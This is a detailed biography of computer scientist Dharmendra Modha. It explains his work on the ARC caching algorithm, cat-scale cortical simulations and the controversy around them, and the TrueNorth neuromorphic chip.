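# Dharmendra Modha: a professional biography

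## Education, first years at IBM and the ARC caching algorithm, 1986–2004

Dharmendra S. Modha is a computer scientist who led IBM's research on brain-inspired computing from July 2004 to July 2026. He now runs a company he started in August 2026. He describes it on his website's *About Me* page as a stealth startup and doesn't name a product. Before his brain-inspired research, he worked on statistics, disk drives and computer memory. The best-known result of those years is the Adaptive Replacement Cache (ARC), a rule for choosing what to keep in a computer's fast memory.

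### Bombay and San Diego

Modha came from a poor family in Mumbai, and neither of his parents had studied beyond the eleventh grade. In 1986, aged 17, he was supervising labourers who scraped paint off iron chairs at a hospital when his mother sent word of a puzzling telegram. He had come first in mathematics, physics and chemistry in Maharashtra's statewide entrance examination. Piore tells this story in *The Quest to Build a Silicon Brain*, a magazine profile, presumably from Modha's own recollection. The result took him to the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay, where he earned a degree in computer science and engineering in 1990. That year he also started a company in Mumbai, S.O.L.U.T.I.O.N.S. IIT Bombay's alumni profile, *Dr. Dharmendra S. Modha*, calls it an instant success but does not describe its business or give any figures.

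Modha arrived at the University of California, San Diego, in 1991 for a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, when artificial neural networks were back in favour. A neural network is a program or circuit made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by its weight, adds the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs for a set of examples. An early version, the perceptron, had only two layers of units and could separate two groups of points only if a straight line could divide them. In the 1980s engineers found a way to train networks with more layers in between, which can draw much more irregular boundaries. Interest returned quickly, and Piore puts attendance at a 1987 neural network conference in San Diego at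 about 1,500.

Modha's thesis belongs to the mathematical side of that revival. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Dharmendra S. Modha* lists it as *Universal Prediction of Stationary Random Processes* (1995), with Elias Masry as adviser. The problem is to predict the next value of a randomly fluctuating quantity from its past values, when its statistics do not change over time (the meaning of "stationary"). In principle, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the expected next value given all the past ones. In practice, nobody knows the function that gives this expected value or how many past values matter to it.

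Standard methods for estimating an unknown function assume independent observations, but successive values of a process are not independent. In *Minimum complexity regression estimation with weakly dependent observations*, Modha and Masry (1996) built on an existing framework in which the statistician picks, from a list of candidate models, the one with the best trade-off between fit and complexity. They extended it to data in which observations more than a fixed number of steps apart are independent, and to data in which the dependence fades with distance. This required extending Bernstein's inequality, a classical bound on how far an average of random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. They then worked out how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate when the candidate models are neural networks.

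Modha and Masry (1998), in *Memory-universal prediction of stationary random processes*, addressed prediction when the length of a process's memory is unknown. Their procedure uses the data to choose the number of past values and the size of the model, again with a penalty for complexity. They proved that if the next value depends only on the last three, for example, the procedure's error shrinks at the same rate as that of a forecaster who knows this in advance. The informed forecaster may still do better on a short record, because the guarantee covers only the rate. For processes with infinite memory they proved a weaker result, that one version of the procedure eventually converges on the right predictor.

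### Almaden and Treelet

IBM's Almaden Research Center in San Jose hired Modha in 1997, and his affiliation there is listed in the 1998 paper as "net.Mining". The World Wide Web was filling up with files that could differ in tens of thousands of characteristics. One way to organize them is clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar items without anyone labelling them beforehand. For text, the usual approach is to count how often each word in the vocabulary appears in a document. These counts make each document a point in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, and nearly all of its coordinates are zero.

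Modha credits himself with clustering algorithms for IBM's services business and with contributions to coding theory for disk drives. This kind of coding adds structure to the stored bits so that the drive can recover them from a noisy signal. He names no product and gives no figures for either claim, and most of the awards he lists alongside them came from IBM.

Modha founded his second company, Treelet, Inc., in Silicon Valley in 2000. According to his IIT Bombay alumni profile, he left IBM to do so, did not succeed with the company, and rejoined IBM in 2002. His own page gives the same year for Treelet but lists his IBM career as 1997 to July 2026, with no break. The two accounts are consistent if those dates mark when he first joined and last left. The alumni profile is out of date in other respects (it still lists him as IBM's chief scientist for brain-inspired computing), but it is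 more specific about this period, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it here. If it is right, he presented ARC at most a little over a year after his return.

### The caching problem

In the von Neumann architecture, the usual computer design, memory and processor are separate and data moves between them. Fast memory is expensive, so designers put small fast memories in front of large slow ones. *ARC* (Megiddo and Modha, 2003) opens with a sentence from a 1946 report in which Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann foresaw such a hierarchy. Nimrod Megiddo, Modha's co-author, was an Almaden colleague who had published on optimisation and game theory.

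A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data the computer is likely to need again soon. The data moves in blocks of equal size, called pages. A request for a page already in the cache is called a hit. On a miss, the page is not in the cache, and the computer has to fetch it from the slower store. Once the cache is full, the computer must choose a page to remove on every miss. The main measure of a rule for making this choice is its hit ratio, the share of requests the cache can serve.

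The standard rule, LRU ("least recently used"), discards the page that has gone unused the longest. It takes little computation and works well when recent use is a good guide to future use, but it fails on long one-time scans. For example, a cache might be full, with 1,000 pages that a database needs every few minutes, when a backup program reads 5,000 other pages in one quick pass. Each page the backup reads becomes the most recently used, so LRU discards a database page to make room for it. After the first 1,000 reads, the cache holds only pages that the backup will never read again.

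The opposite rule, discarding the page with the fewest uses, handles scans well. But it keeps pages that were popular long ago, and the time it takes per request grows with the size of the cache. Several algorithms of the 1990s and early 2000s tried to combine recency with frequency, but most had a setting that somebody had to choose. Megiddo and Modha showed that the best setting for a small cache can be the worst for a large one. They tested LRU-2, which discards the page whose second-to-last use is furthest back, by replaying the disk requests of a Windows workstation. When they moved LRU-2's setting from the lowest value they tried to the highest, the hit ratio rose from 0.87% to 4.07% in a cache of 1,024 pages but fell from 25.79% to 14.58% in a cache of 65,536 pages.

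### How ARC works

ARC divides the cached pages between two lists. T1 holds pages that the computer has requested once recently, and T2 holds pages that it has requested at least twice. Each has a "ghost" list attached: B1 records pages lately evicted from T1, and B2 records pages lately evicted from T2. A ghost entry is only the page's identity, since the data itself is gone. If the cache has room for c pages, the four lists together cover at most 2c, half with data and half without. A number p, anywhere from 0 to c, is the current target size for T1, and T2 gets the rest. Every request then falls under one of four cases:

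- The page is in T1 or T2. This is a hit, and ARC moves the page to the top of T2.
- The page is in B1. This is a miss, but it suggests that T1 was too short, so ARC raises p, makes room, fetches the page and puts it at the top of T2.
- The page is in B2. ARC lowers p, and otherwise does the same.
- The page is in none of the lists. ARC makes room if necessary, fetches the page and puts it at the top of T1, and p stays where it is.

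To make room, ARC normally evicts the oldest page in T1 and records it in B1 if T1 is longer than its target, p. Otherwise, it evicts the oldest page in T2 and records it in B2. If T1 is exactly at its target, a request for a page in B2 makes ARC evict from T1 instead.

What remains is how far p should move. Megiddo and Modha (2004), in *Outperforming LRU with an Adaptive Replacement Cache Algorithm*, give the rule as follows, where |B1| stands for the number of entries in B1:

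- after a hit in B1, the new p is min(c, p + max(|B2|/|B1|, 1));
- after a hit in B2, the new p is max(0, p − max(|B1|/|B2|, 1)).

Suppose a cache has room for 4 pages, p is 1, B1 has one entry and B2 has three. A request for the page in B1 raises p by |B2|/|B1|, which is 3, to its maximum of 4. T1 is now below its target, so ARC evicts the oldest page in T2 to make room. Each brand-new page will displace another page from T2 until a later ghost hit lowers p. If the request had been for a page in B2, the ratio would have been one third, so the minimum step of 1 would have applied and p would have dropped to 0.

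A hit in the shorter ghost list moves the target further than a hit in the longer one. Megiddo and Modha offer only the intuition that the cache should invest in whichever list is performing best. A plausible explanation is that a shorter list has fewer chances of a hit, so each hit is stronger evidence.

When the backup program runs again, its 5,000 pages enter at the top of T1, move to the bottom, pass into B1 and drop out. They never enter T2 because nothing requests them a second time. The 2003 paper states that a scan never flushes pages out of T2, which is slightly too strong. If p is high when the scan begins, as it is at the end of the example above, T1 first grows to its target size by taking space from T2. The damage is limited because the database soon requests the pages it has lost. Those requests hit B2 and lower p, while the scan produces no hits in B1 to raise it.

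ARC needs little more computing time and memory than LRU. Its work per request does not grow with cache size, and in one working implementation its extra records took up 0.75% of the cache's size. On one workstation's requests, the bookkeeping took 13 to 17 seconds for ARC, depending on cache size, compared with 12 to 17 for LRU and 27 to 33 for LRU-2.

### The tests

Megiddo and Modha tested ARC on traces, which are recordings of the requests that reach a disk. They counted only reads and began each run with an empty cache. In the abstract they report using 23 real-life traces, but only 19 of the 23 listed in the paper are separate recordings: fourteen from Windows NT workstations, three from a web search engine and two from databases. Of the other four, one is "SPC1-like", a synthetic benchmark for storage controllers that mixes long scans with random requests, and three join or merge recordings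 already on the list.

The table gives hit ratios in percent for six of the 23. The last column shows the best hit ratio a fixed p could have achieved, with p chosen in hindsight for each workload and cache size.

| Workload | Cache | LRU | ARC | Best fixed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPC1-like benchmark | 4 GB | 9.19 | 20.00 | 20.11 |
| Workstation P4 | 16 MB | 5.24 | 11.24 | 9.11 |
| Workstation P6 | 16 MB | 4.24 | 23.84 | 22.62 |
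| Workstation P8 | 16 MB | 17.18 | 27.51 | 28.92 |
| Database server, seven days | 1 GB | 11.65 | 22.52 | 18.72 |
| All 14 workstations merged | 128 MB | 38.05 | 39.91 | 39.40 |

The last two columns show that ARC comes close to the best fixed setting of p, or beats it, without advance information about the workload. It can beat a fixed setting because it adjusts p as it runs. On P4, the target p ranged from 0 to the full cache size, so no single value would have suited the whole workload. On P8, the same narrow range of p was right throughout, and the constant adjustment slightly reduced ARC's performance.

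Megiddo and Modha call the algorithm "empirically universal", borrowing "universal" from data compression. As in Modha's work with Masry, the aim is plainly for a method that isn't given a parameter to do as well as one that is. The claim for ARC is empirical because it rests on this set of traces, whereas the prediction papers have theorems.

*One Up on LRU* (Megiddo and Modha, 2003), a magazine article with working code, claims that ARC beats LRU at every cache size on every workload. Their conference paper reports a minor exception on the merged search-engine traces with a 16 GB cache, where LRU's hit ratio was 87.30% and ARC's was 87.26%.

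ARC's results were closer to those of other improved rules, and some beat it. On P8 with a 16 MB cache, a rule called 2Q reached a hit rate of 31.33% after the testers tuned it in hindsight, against ARC's 27.51%. With a 32 MB cache, MQ, which tunes itself, beat ARC by 48.26% to 43.42%. On an hour of requests to a database, with a cache of 1,000 pages, ARC scored 38.93% and LRU 32.83%, while an ideal rule that can see future requests would have scored 53.61%. The case for ARC was always more that it did well everywhere without tuning than that it had the top score on any given trace.

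### What became of ARC

Modha soon moved on, starting the brain-inspired computing programme in July 2004. He counts caching algorithms for storage controllers, which manage large banks of disks, among his contributions to IBM's business, but he does not name a product.

The developers of ZFS, the file system in Sun's Solaris, adopted and modified ARC. Moellenkamp lists the main changes in *The Adjustable Replacement Cache (ARC) of Solaris ZFS*. The ZFS cache grows and shrinks with the available memory, handles blocks of different sizes (the original assumes equal pages), and can lock pages in use to prevent their eviction. A separate process copies pages close to eviction to a second, larger cache on solid-state drives. ZFS keeps ARC's lists, ghost entries and adaptive target size.

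PostgreSQL, the open-source database, used ARC only briefly. The developer Jan Wieck had adapted the algorithm from the conference paper, and the code was in version 8.0 when the project's developers learned that IBM had applied for a patent. In *Re: ARC patent*, Wieck wrote that he knew of no earlier publication that might defeat the application, and he argued against knowingly releasing code that might infringe a patent. Another participant in the discussion suggested asking IBM for permission, since the company had just opened 500 patents to open-source projects.

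Tom Lane, one of the project's leading developers, looked instead for a way around the claims. In *Re: Escaping the ARC patent*, Lane (2005) proposed dropping the ghost list B2, because having four lists would violate claim 45, and keeping the other three at fixed lengths. This design is close to 2Q, which predates IBM's application. The project replaced ARC with 2Q in the 8.0 branch in March 2005. In the message accompanying the change, Lane (2005) reported that testing so far had shown little if any loss of performance.

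This raises doubts about ARC's advantage, because the fourth list and the moving target are what Megiddo and Modha had added to earlier work. Kevin Brown had already remarked in the same debate that ARC did not seem clearly superior in PostgreSQL. These were informal tests of one database, and in the 2003 paper ARC did beat 2Q when 2Q had to run on standard settings, by 20.00% to 17.88% on the SPC1-like benchmark at 4 GB. But that gap is much smaller than the one between ARC and LRU.

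In 2014 the ARC paper won the Test of Time Award of FAST, the USENIX conference on file and storage technologies where Megiddo and Modha had presented it. USENIX, a computing association, gives these awards to papers that are at least ten years old and have had a lasting impact on their fields, according to the Princeton Department of Computer Science's *USENIX Test of Time Award* (2014), which is about another winner.

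ARC, like LRU, has to move a page to the top of a list on every hit, and more recent caching rules have tried to avoid this work. S3-FIFO uses plain queues, in which pages keep their order of arrival. *SR-Gadgets* (2026) describes it as a small trial queue with 10% of the cache, a main queue with the other 90%, and one ghost queue. A hit only adds to a counter, and a page moves from the trial queue to the main one if it has collected more than one hit when its turn for eviction comes. The three queues resemble ARC's T1, T2 and B1, but the split is fixed, whereas ARC adjusts it. SIEVE, another recent rule, has a single queue. According to *Performance and Cost-Aware Cache Provisioning* (2026), a hit sets one bit, and a pointer that moves from older pages towards newer ones later determines what to evict.

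ARC is now a standard baseline for newer caching algorithms. *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* (2026) evaluates a successor to S3-FIFO on 5,175 production traces from 14 sources, and the simulator released with the paper includes ARC alongside LRU, 2Q and SIEVE. New designs also reuse parts of ARC. *Caching Policies based on Object Sizes* (2026) describes a hybrid, ARC-SIEVE, that keeps ARC's ghost lists and moving target but uses SIEVE to manage pages requested more than once.

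## Brain simulations and the Gordon Bell Prize, 2004–2010

Modha dates his change of field to 16 July 2004, a little over a year after he and Megiddo presented ARC. He had spent about a year thinking about what to do next. In an R&D Magazine profile, *The Day that Changed Everything for Cognitive Computing Pioneer Dharmendra Modha* (2017), he recalled becoming "acutely aware of the finiteness of life". He wanted a project that could change all of computing, even if it would probably fail. He settled on a computer modelled on the brain, which would work alongside ordinary computers rather than compete with them.

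Piore gives a more technical reason. Modha came to think that ordinary computers would need far too much energy to find patterns in all the data arriving from the web and sensors. The brain finds patterns well and runs on about 20 watts.

### The idea of a repeated circuit

Modha's reading in neuroscience led him to Mriganka Sur of MIT. Sur had rerouted the nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The animals could still see as adults. Modha concluded that the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, uses much the same circuit everywhere, and that what each area does depends on what it is connected to. He then found that European researchers had described what looked like such a circuit in cats, with the same six layers repeated across the cortex. If that was right, an engineer would need to work out only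 one circuit and then copy it.

Sur's ferrets are good evidence that one area of cortex can take over work from another. They are weaker evidence that enough copies of a circuit would do anything useful in a computer, because the rewired cortex was still part of a living animal that learned from what it saw.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), IBM was so pleased with ARC and its patent that it gave Modha a free hand. This may be slightly exaggerated, since according to the R&D Magazine profile, IBM approved and funded his idea in 2006, two years after he had it. On 22 August of that year, Modha (2006) announced his new post at Almaden in *Manager of Cognitive Computing Group* and said he was hiring. "Cognitive computing" was his name at the time for what he later called brain-inspired computing. According to a press article that Modha (2008) reposted on his website,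 he did not know whether he would ever get to a brain-like computer.

### How the simulator worked

Modha's team first wanted to know how large a network of artificial neurons IBM's supercomputers could simulate. They wrote a simulator, C2, in which the neurons communicate by spikes. A spike is a brief, all-or-nothing signal that a neuron sends to other neurons, through connections called synapses, when its input passes a threshold. IBM researchers had already simulated 512 neurons in 1956.

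A real neuron has a tree of branches, and the signals arriving on them interact before they reach the cell body. C2 treats each neuron as a single point with no branches, and a simple equation tracks its state. Modha (2007), in *FAQs and Summary*, explained how the program moves such a network forward in steps of one millisecond:

- At every step, C2 updates every neuron. A neuron fires if its input has taken it past the threshold.
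- The spike reaches the neuron's outgoing synapses after a delay of 1 to 20 milliseconds, which stands for the time a signal takes to travel along a nerve fibre.
- C2 updates a synapse only when the neuron at one end of it has fired. It adjusts the strength of the synapse and, if necessary, the state of the receiving neuron.

The adjustment follows a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In its usual form, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker if it fires just after.

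Skipping idle synapses greatly reduces the computation. Each neuron in the rat-scale model had about 8,000 synapses. Modha assumed that a neuron fires once a second on average, so each synapse needs two updates per simulated second, one for each neuron it joins, instead of the 1,000 required if it were updated every millisecond. The model still needed 896 billion synapse updates per simulated second, compared with 55 billion neuron updates. Modha's figures imply about a 500-fold reduction in synapse updates, and he specifies that C2 skips idle synapses but updates every neuron. Piore describes the method less exactly, writing that the team made the simulation a thousand times faster by concentrating on neurons that had recently fired.

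The team spread the neurons and synapses over thousands of processors, each with its own memory. A single spike might have to reach synapses on many other processors, so C2 bundled spike messages to reduce the traffic. All the processors synchronized at every time step. The state of every synapse had to fit in main memory, which left about 16 bytes for each one.

### From mouse to cat

The first result was a network of 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each. Modha reported it in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (2007), after a conference in February 2007. He equated the network with one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex, and later called it 40% of mouse scale. The team presented a rat-scale model that November. *Archives for 2009* (Modha, 2009) lists the full sequence of runs, all on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers. The table's rat-scale counts come from his 2007 summary,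 and its last column shows how many times slower than real time each simulation ran.

| Scale | Date | Processors | Memory | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse (40%) | December 2006 | 4,096 | 1 TB | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 |
| Rat | April 2007 | 32,768 | 8 TB | 55 million | 442 billion | about 10 |
| Human (1%) | March 2009 | 32,768 | 32 TB | 200 million | 2 trillion | 100–1,000 |
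| Cat | November 2009 (announced) | 147,456 | 144 TB | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 100–1,000 |

According to Piore, the team could not get past about 8 million neurons until it found a way to ignore inactive ones. Bigger machines seem to have mattered at least as much. The rat-scale run used eight times as much memory and eight times as many processors as the mouse-scale run to simulate about nine times as many synapses, and it was no faster relative to real time. All four runs had between 16 and 20 bytes of memory per synapse, so model size grew nearly in proportion to memory.

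The slowdown also depended on how often the neurons fired. The rat-scale model took nine seconds to simulate one second of activity when its neurons fired once a second on average. If they had fired five times a second, it would have taken 45 seconds.

The cat-scale model ran on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan, Steven Esser, Horst Simon and Modha described it in the paper "The Cat is Out of the Bag". The announcement gave rounder figures of 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. Modha put the largest model at about 4.5% of the human cortex and, besides the range in the table, gave a speed of 1/83 of real time. One second of activity therefore took between about 1.5 and 15 minutes to simulate, partly because the time step was now a tenth of a millisecond, so each simulated second had ten times as many steps as before.

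This model was more biologically detailed than the rat-scale one. Its neurons could adapt their firing rate, its synapses imitated four types of channel found in the cortex, and much of its wiring followed statistics from a detailed study of the cat. It also included the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. But it still represented each neuron as a single point. The simulated cortex was not divided into areas for vision or movement, and it lacked the long-distance connections that join such areas in an animal.

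In one demonstration, the researchers gave the network a stimulus shaped like the IBM logo and watched the activity spread through the layers. Modha wrote that the spread looked remarkably like what experimenters see in real brains, and that the network also alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep. He cautioned that the network was not learning the logo.

He also predicted that a human-scale simulation in near real time might become possible in 2019. It would need 4 petabytes of memory and over an exaflop of computing power, a billion billion operations a second. Two years earlier, he had extrapolated from the rat-scale run and estimated 3.2 petabytes and only 36.8 petaflops, less than a twenty-fifth of the computing power. The estimates differ because the earlier one allowed for a slower simulation with a simpler neuron model.

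### The Gordon Bell Prize

On 19 November 2009 the paper won an ACM Gordon Bell Prize, an award for achievement in high-performance computing. Berkeley Lab (2009), where Simon worked, reported that the team won in the special category, not the main one, for innovative techniques that brought a real application to new levels of performance. Modha announced the award as "the ACM Gordon Bell Prize". He explained in the same post that the committee may give a special award beside the main prize, for instance for innovative techniques, but he did not say which one his team had received.

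The judges gave the award for a feat of computing, so it is little evidence of whether the model resembled a cat's brain. IBM later chose the paper from more than 145 for one of its own best-paper awards, and Modha (2010) quoted a citation praising it for combining neuroscience with computer science.

### Markram's letter

Four days after the prize, Henry Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, to call the work a scam. Burt (2009) reported the letter the next day in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, and jbenet (2012) later posted the full text. Markram, a neuroscientist at the Ecole Polytechnique Federale de Lausanne in Switzerland, led Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue in fine biological detail. He competed with Modha for attention and also used an IBM Blue Gene. He accused Modha of riding on Blue Brain's publicity.

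Markram's main scientific objection was that the simulated neurons were points, with no branches and no detailed ion channels (the pores through which a real neuron generates its electrical signals). He also called the synapses trivial. IEEE Spectrum credits him with discovering the learning rule the simulation used, and he thought using it in so crude a model was a joke. He denied that the simulation was a technical advance. Researchers had run such networks for decades, he wrote, and several existing simulators could do the same on a large enough computer. His own group had run tens of millions of point neurons as a benchmark before it bought its Blue Gene.

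The word "cat" angered him most. He wrote that the model was not even close to an ant's brain in complexity, and that it was unethical to let the public believe anyone had simulated a cat's. He had evidently complained to Meyerson before about the mouse simulation.

Modha had already answered this last charge in his public writing. Two years earlier, in his summary of the rat-scale work, he asked "Is it a Rat Brain?" and answered "No." He called any simulation a kind of cartoon and wrote that biophysical realism was not his aim. In the post announcing the cat-scale model, the day before the prize, he wrote that it "does not chase the rat". According to IEEE Spectrum, he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, saying that it was a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain.

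Some accounts remained inaccurate despite the correction. Discover wrote that IBM's simulation "packs more brainpower than a cat" and attributed the simulation to BlueMatter, a separate program for mapping nerve fibres. In its own announcement, Berkeley Lab described a "near real-time" simulation of "a brain" with 1 billion neurons, but the model covered only cortex and thalamus and ran at best about a hundred times slower than real time.

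Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University whose group worked for IBM's competitors in the same DARPA programme, defended Modha's work on the computing. He told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other simulators could handle 147,000 processors, and was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3% between them. Markram's claim that anyone could have done it is hard to believe without a demonstration, since his own benchmark was at least ten times smaller. His claim that the result depended largely on having a big computer is stronger, and the memory figures above support it.

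"Cat-scale" means that the model has at least as many neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex. It doesn't mean that they are wired like a particular cat's, that each neuron behaves like a real one, or that the model can see or hunt. In that sense the claim was true and "hoax" was unfair. But counts are a poor guide to how close a model is to a brain, and people are likely to read a series named after the mouse, the rat and the cat as progress towards human intelligence. Modha kept correcting this misreading, so he must have known people would make it, but he went on using the names.

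Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* points out that Markram's own project, Blue Brain, had no well-defined test of success either. More detail makes a model more realistic only if the detail is right and matters to what the brain does, and in 2009 nobody knew how much detail was enough.

### The macaque map

Modha's team next addressed the missing long-distance wiring. With Stanford researchers, it had developed BlueMatter, a program that estimated this wiring in living people from MRI scans that track how water diffuses along nerve fibres. BlueMatter generated 180 billion candidate pathways and selected a set that best fitted the scans as a whole. This evidence is indirect, because the scans are coarse compared with the fibres and many sets of pathways can fit the same scans.

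Decades of tracing studies had produced more direct evidence for the macaque monkey. In a tracing study, an anatomist injects a substance into one region of the brain and looks for where it travels along the nerve fibres. Each study covers only a few connections. Using a public database that neuroscientists had already compiled, Modha and Raghavendra Singh, of IBM Research in India, combined the results of 410 studies into a single network.

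Modha announced the brain map on 27 July 2010 in *Breaking News* (Modha 2010). It has 383 regions and 6,602 long-distance connections, and covers the cortex, the thalamus and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Some regions lie inside others because the map includes both large divisions and their parts. With only the smallest regions, the map has 266 regions and 2,602 connections.

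Singh and Modha made their data public. Other neuroscientists have used it to study questions such as whether the brain's best-connected regions form a tightly linked group that shortens the paths between all the other regions. Modha's team used the map to lay out the connections in Compass, its much larger 2012 simulation.

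## From SyNAPSE to TrueNorth and the IBM Fellowship, 2008–2019

While his team was still enlarging its simulations, Modha got the money to build hardware. In 2008 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, asked for proposals under a programme called SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics). "Neuromorphic" electronics imitate nerve cells, and "plastic" connections change with use, as they do in an animal's brain when it learns. The long-term target was a machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Modha thought DARPA had probably based the number of synapses on estimates for the human brain, which range from 60 to 240 trillion. He wanted the whole system to fit in a shoebox. Popular Science's *New Computer Chip Modeled on a Living Brain Can Learn and Remember* gives its planned power consumption as one kilowatt-hour, presumably a slip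 for one kilowatt, since kilowatt-hours measure energy, not power.

DARPA awarded IBM and its university partners $4.9 million in November 2008. It later added $16.1 million, and another $21 million in 2011, for a total of $42 million. By August 2014 IBM's share had reached about $53 million. *IBM seeks customers for neural network breakthrough* (Electronics360, 2014) similarly reports that the project had used more than $50 million. A competing team led by HRL Laboratories had received $34.5 million by 2011.

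### Two chips with 256 neurons each

IBM unveiled two prototype chips in August 2011. Frazzoli (2019), in *IBM's neuromorphic initiative keeps heading TrueNorth*, gives their names as San Francisco and Golden Gate. Each had 256 neurons, roughly as many as a worm. One had 262,144 programmable synapses, which engineers set in advance. The other had 65,536 learning synapses, which changed with the chip's activity.

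The programmable design took up 4.2 square millimetres and used 45 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per spike. IBM and Cornell researchers had it steer a robot through a virtual environment, play the video game Pong, recognize handwritten digits and recall a stored pattern when given only part of it. None of these tasks was hard for an ordinary computer in 2011, but the researchers wanted to show that one small, low-power circuit could do them all with different settings.

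The saving comes from placing memory beside the circuits that compute. In the von Neumann architecture, a processor simulating a neuron has to fetch the neuron's connections from a separate memory. Rajit Manohar of Cornell, who worked on the chips, told Popular Science that a neuron changes only its own state, so the circuit that computes the state can be beside the one that stores it. Other groups, including Hewlett-Packard's, were working on memristors, new components that could serve as artificial synapses. Modha thought the choice of component was secondary, because a memory cell of any kind stores a bit but can't compute.

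TrueNorth, the large chip that followed, grew out of Golden Gate, which was evidently the programmable prototype, because TrueNorth's synapses cannot learn on the chip. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) points out this limitation, which means engineers have to train a network on other computers and then load it. TrueNorth therefore lacked the "adaptive plastic" electronics named in DARPA's title, and in 2014 Modha still listed on-chip learning as something to add.

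### Inside a TrueNorth core

TrueNorth consists of 4,096 copies of one small circuit, called a core. A core has 256 input lines, 256 neurons and a grid in which every line crosses every neuron, which makes 65,536 crossings. Each crossing is a synapse. The neurons normally update once a millisecond, and the team calls each update a tick. In one tick, the following happens:

1. A spike arrives on an input line and travels along it past all 256 neurons.
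2. Each crossing stores one bit, which switches the connection there on or off. The spike affects only the neurons whose crossings are on.
3. Each of those neurons adds a weight to its running total. The neuron has a table of four weights, whole numbers from −255 to 255, and the line's type (1, 2, 3 or 4) determines which of them applies.
4. The neuron then adds a constant called the leak. The leak is often negative, so that old input gradually fades.
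5. If the total has reached the neuron's threshold, the neuron fires and resets, for example to zero. Otherwise it keeps the total for the next tick.

*Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (Esser, Merolla and colleagues, 2016) gives the update to the running total V as V(t+1) = V(t) + Σ xᵢ(t)wᵢ + L, where xᵢ is 1 if a spike has arrived on line i and 0 if not, wᵢ is that line's weight, and L is the leak.

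Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 4 and a leak of −1. Line A has a weight of +3 and line B has a weight of −2. The total starts at zero.

| Tick | Spikes on | New total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 + 3 − 1 = 2 | No spike |
| 2 | A and B | 2 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 2 | No spike |
| 3 | A | 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 | Fires and resets to 0 |

Without the leak, the total would have reached 4 at the second tick, and the neuron would have fired then.

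When a neuron fires, it sends a message to one input line on one core, which may be anywhere on the chip. The message carries the number of cores to cross in each direction, and the cores pass it along until it arrives. It then fans out through that core's grid to as many as 256 neurons. Sending one message instead of as many as 256 keeps long-distance traffic low. But a neuron cannot reach two cores by itself, so the programmer has to use up other neurons as copies of it.

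### Compass

Before the chip existed, the team simulated it with a program called Compass. Like the earlier C2 simulator, Compass ran on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers, but it simulated TrueNorth cores rather than models of biological neurons. Its spikes matched the hardware's exactly, so the team could write applications before it had a chip and check the chip's logic against the simulation. Before manufacture, Modha offered a $1,000 bottle of champagne to anyone who found a bug. Nobody did, but it took another year and tests on the finished chip to be sure there was no fatal bug.

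Modha's team also used Compass for the largest of his simulations. In October 2012 they ran it on all 96 racks of Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with about 1.6 million processor cores. The simulated machine had 2.084 billion TrueNorth cores, with 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took almost 26 minutes. Modha later calculated that a computer able to run it in real time would need 12 gigawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts.

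This run passed DARPA's target of 100 trillion synapses, but its total evidently counts every crossing, whether or not the connection there was on. Multiplying 2.084 billion cores by 65,536 crossings per core gives 137 trillion. DARPA's target also implied 10,000 synapses per neuron. TrueNorth has 256 per neuron, so the team simulated 53 times the target number of neurons to get enough synapses.

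After the dispute over the cat-scale simulation, Modha attached a clarification to the announcement: "We have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain." Only the number of synapses came from the human brain. The neurons did the simple arithmetic described above. The team divided them into 77 regions, used its macaque map to connect the regions, and connected neurons within each region at random. The published result concerns how activity spread through this network, which the team had not trained for any task.

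### The million-neuron chip

Modha's team had promised DARPA a chip with 1,024 cores, but in November 2011 it decided to build one with four times as many. The engineers cut the prototype core's area to a fifteenth and its power to a hundredth. Samsung manufactured the chip, which had 5.4 billion transistors, one million neurons and 256 million synapses. Merolla, Arthur and Alvarez-Icaza, with colleagues at IBM and Cornell, described it in *Science* in August 2014.

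IBM (2014) announced that the chip used 70 milliwatts when running in real time and could perform 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, which together imply about 3.2 billion operations a second. The chip would perform about 268 billion a second if every connection were on and every line carried a spike at every tick. The 70 milliwatts figure therefore applies to a quiet network that uses little more than 1% of the chip's capacity. The design saves energy because a core has almost nothing to do when there are no spikes to process. Modha wrote that the chip "has no clock", and messages between cores do travel without one, but a slow clock of 1,000 beats a second still sets the ticks.

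Merolla and colleagues also measured the chip's power use on a practical task, finding and labeling people, cyclists and vehicles in a video. The chip used 63 milliwatts to process the 400-by-240-pixel video at 30 frames a second.

The comparisons with other hardware are less convincing. According to Portside's *IBM Researchers Make A Chip Full of Artificial Neurons*, TrueNorth used 176,000 times less energy than a conventional processor. But that processor was running Compass, simulating TrueNorth spike by spike. Someone who wanted to find cars in a video would use a program written for an ordinary processor. Science News' *Brain-inspired computer chip mimics 1 million neurons* (2014) calls a direct comparison difficult, but suggests that a conventional chip would still need at least a thousand times the energy for the video task.

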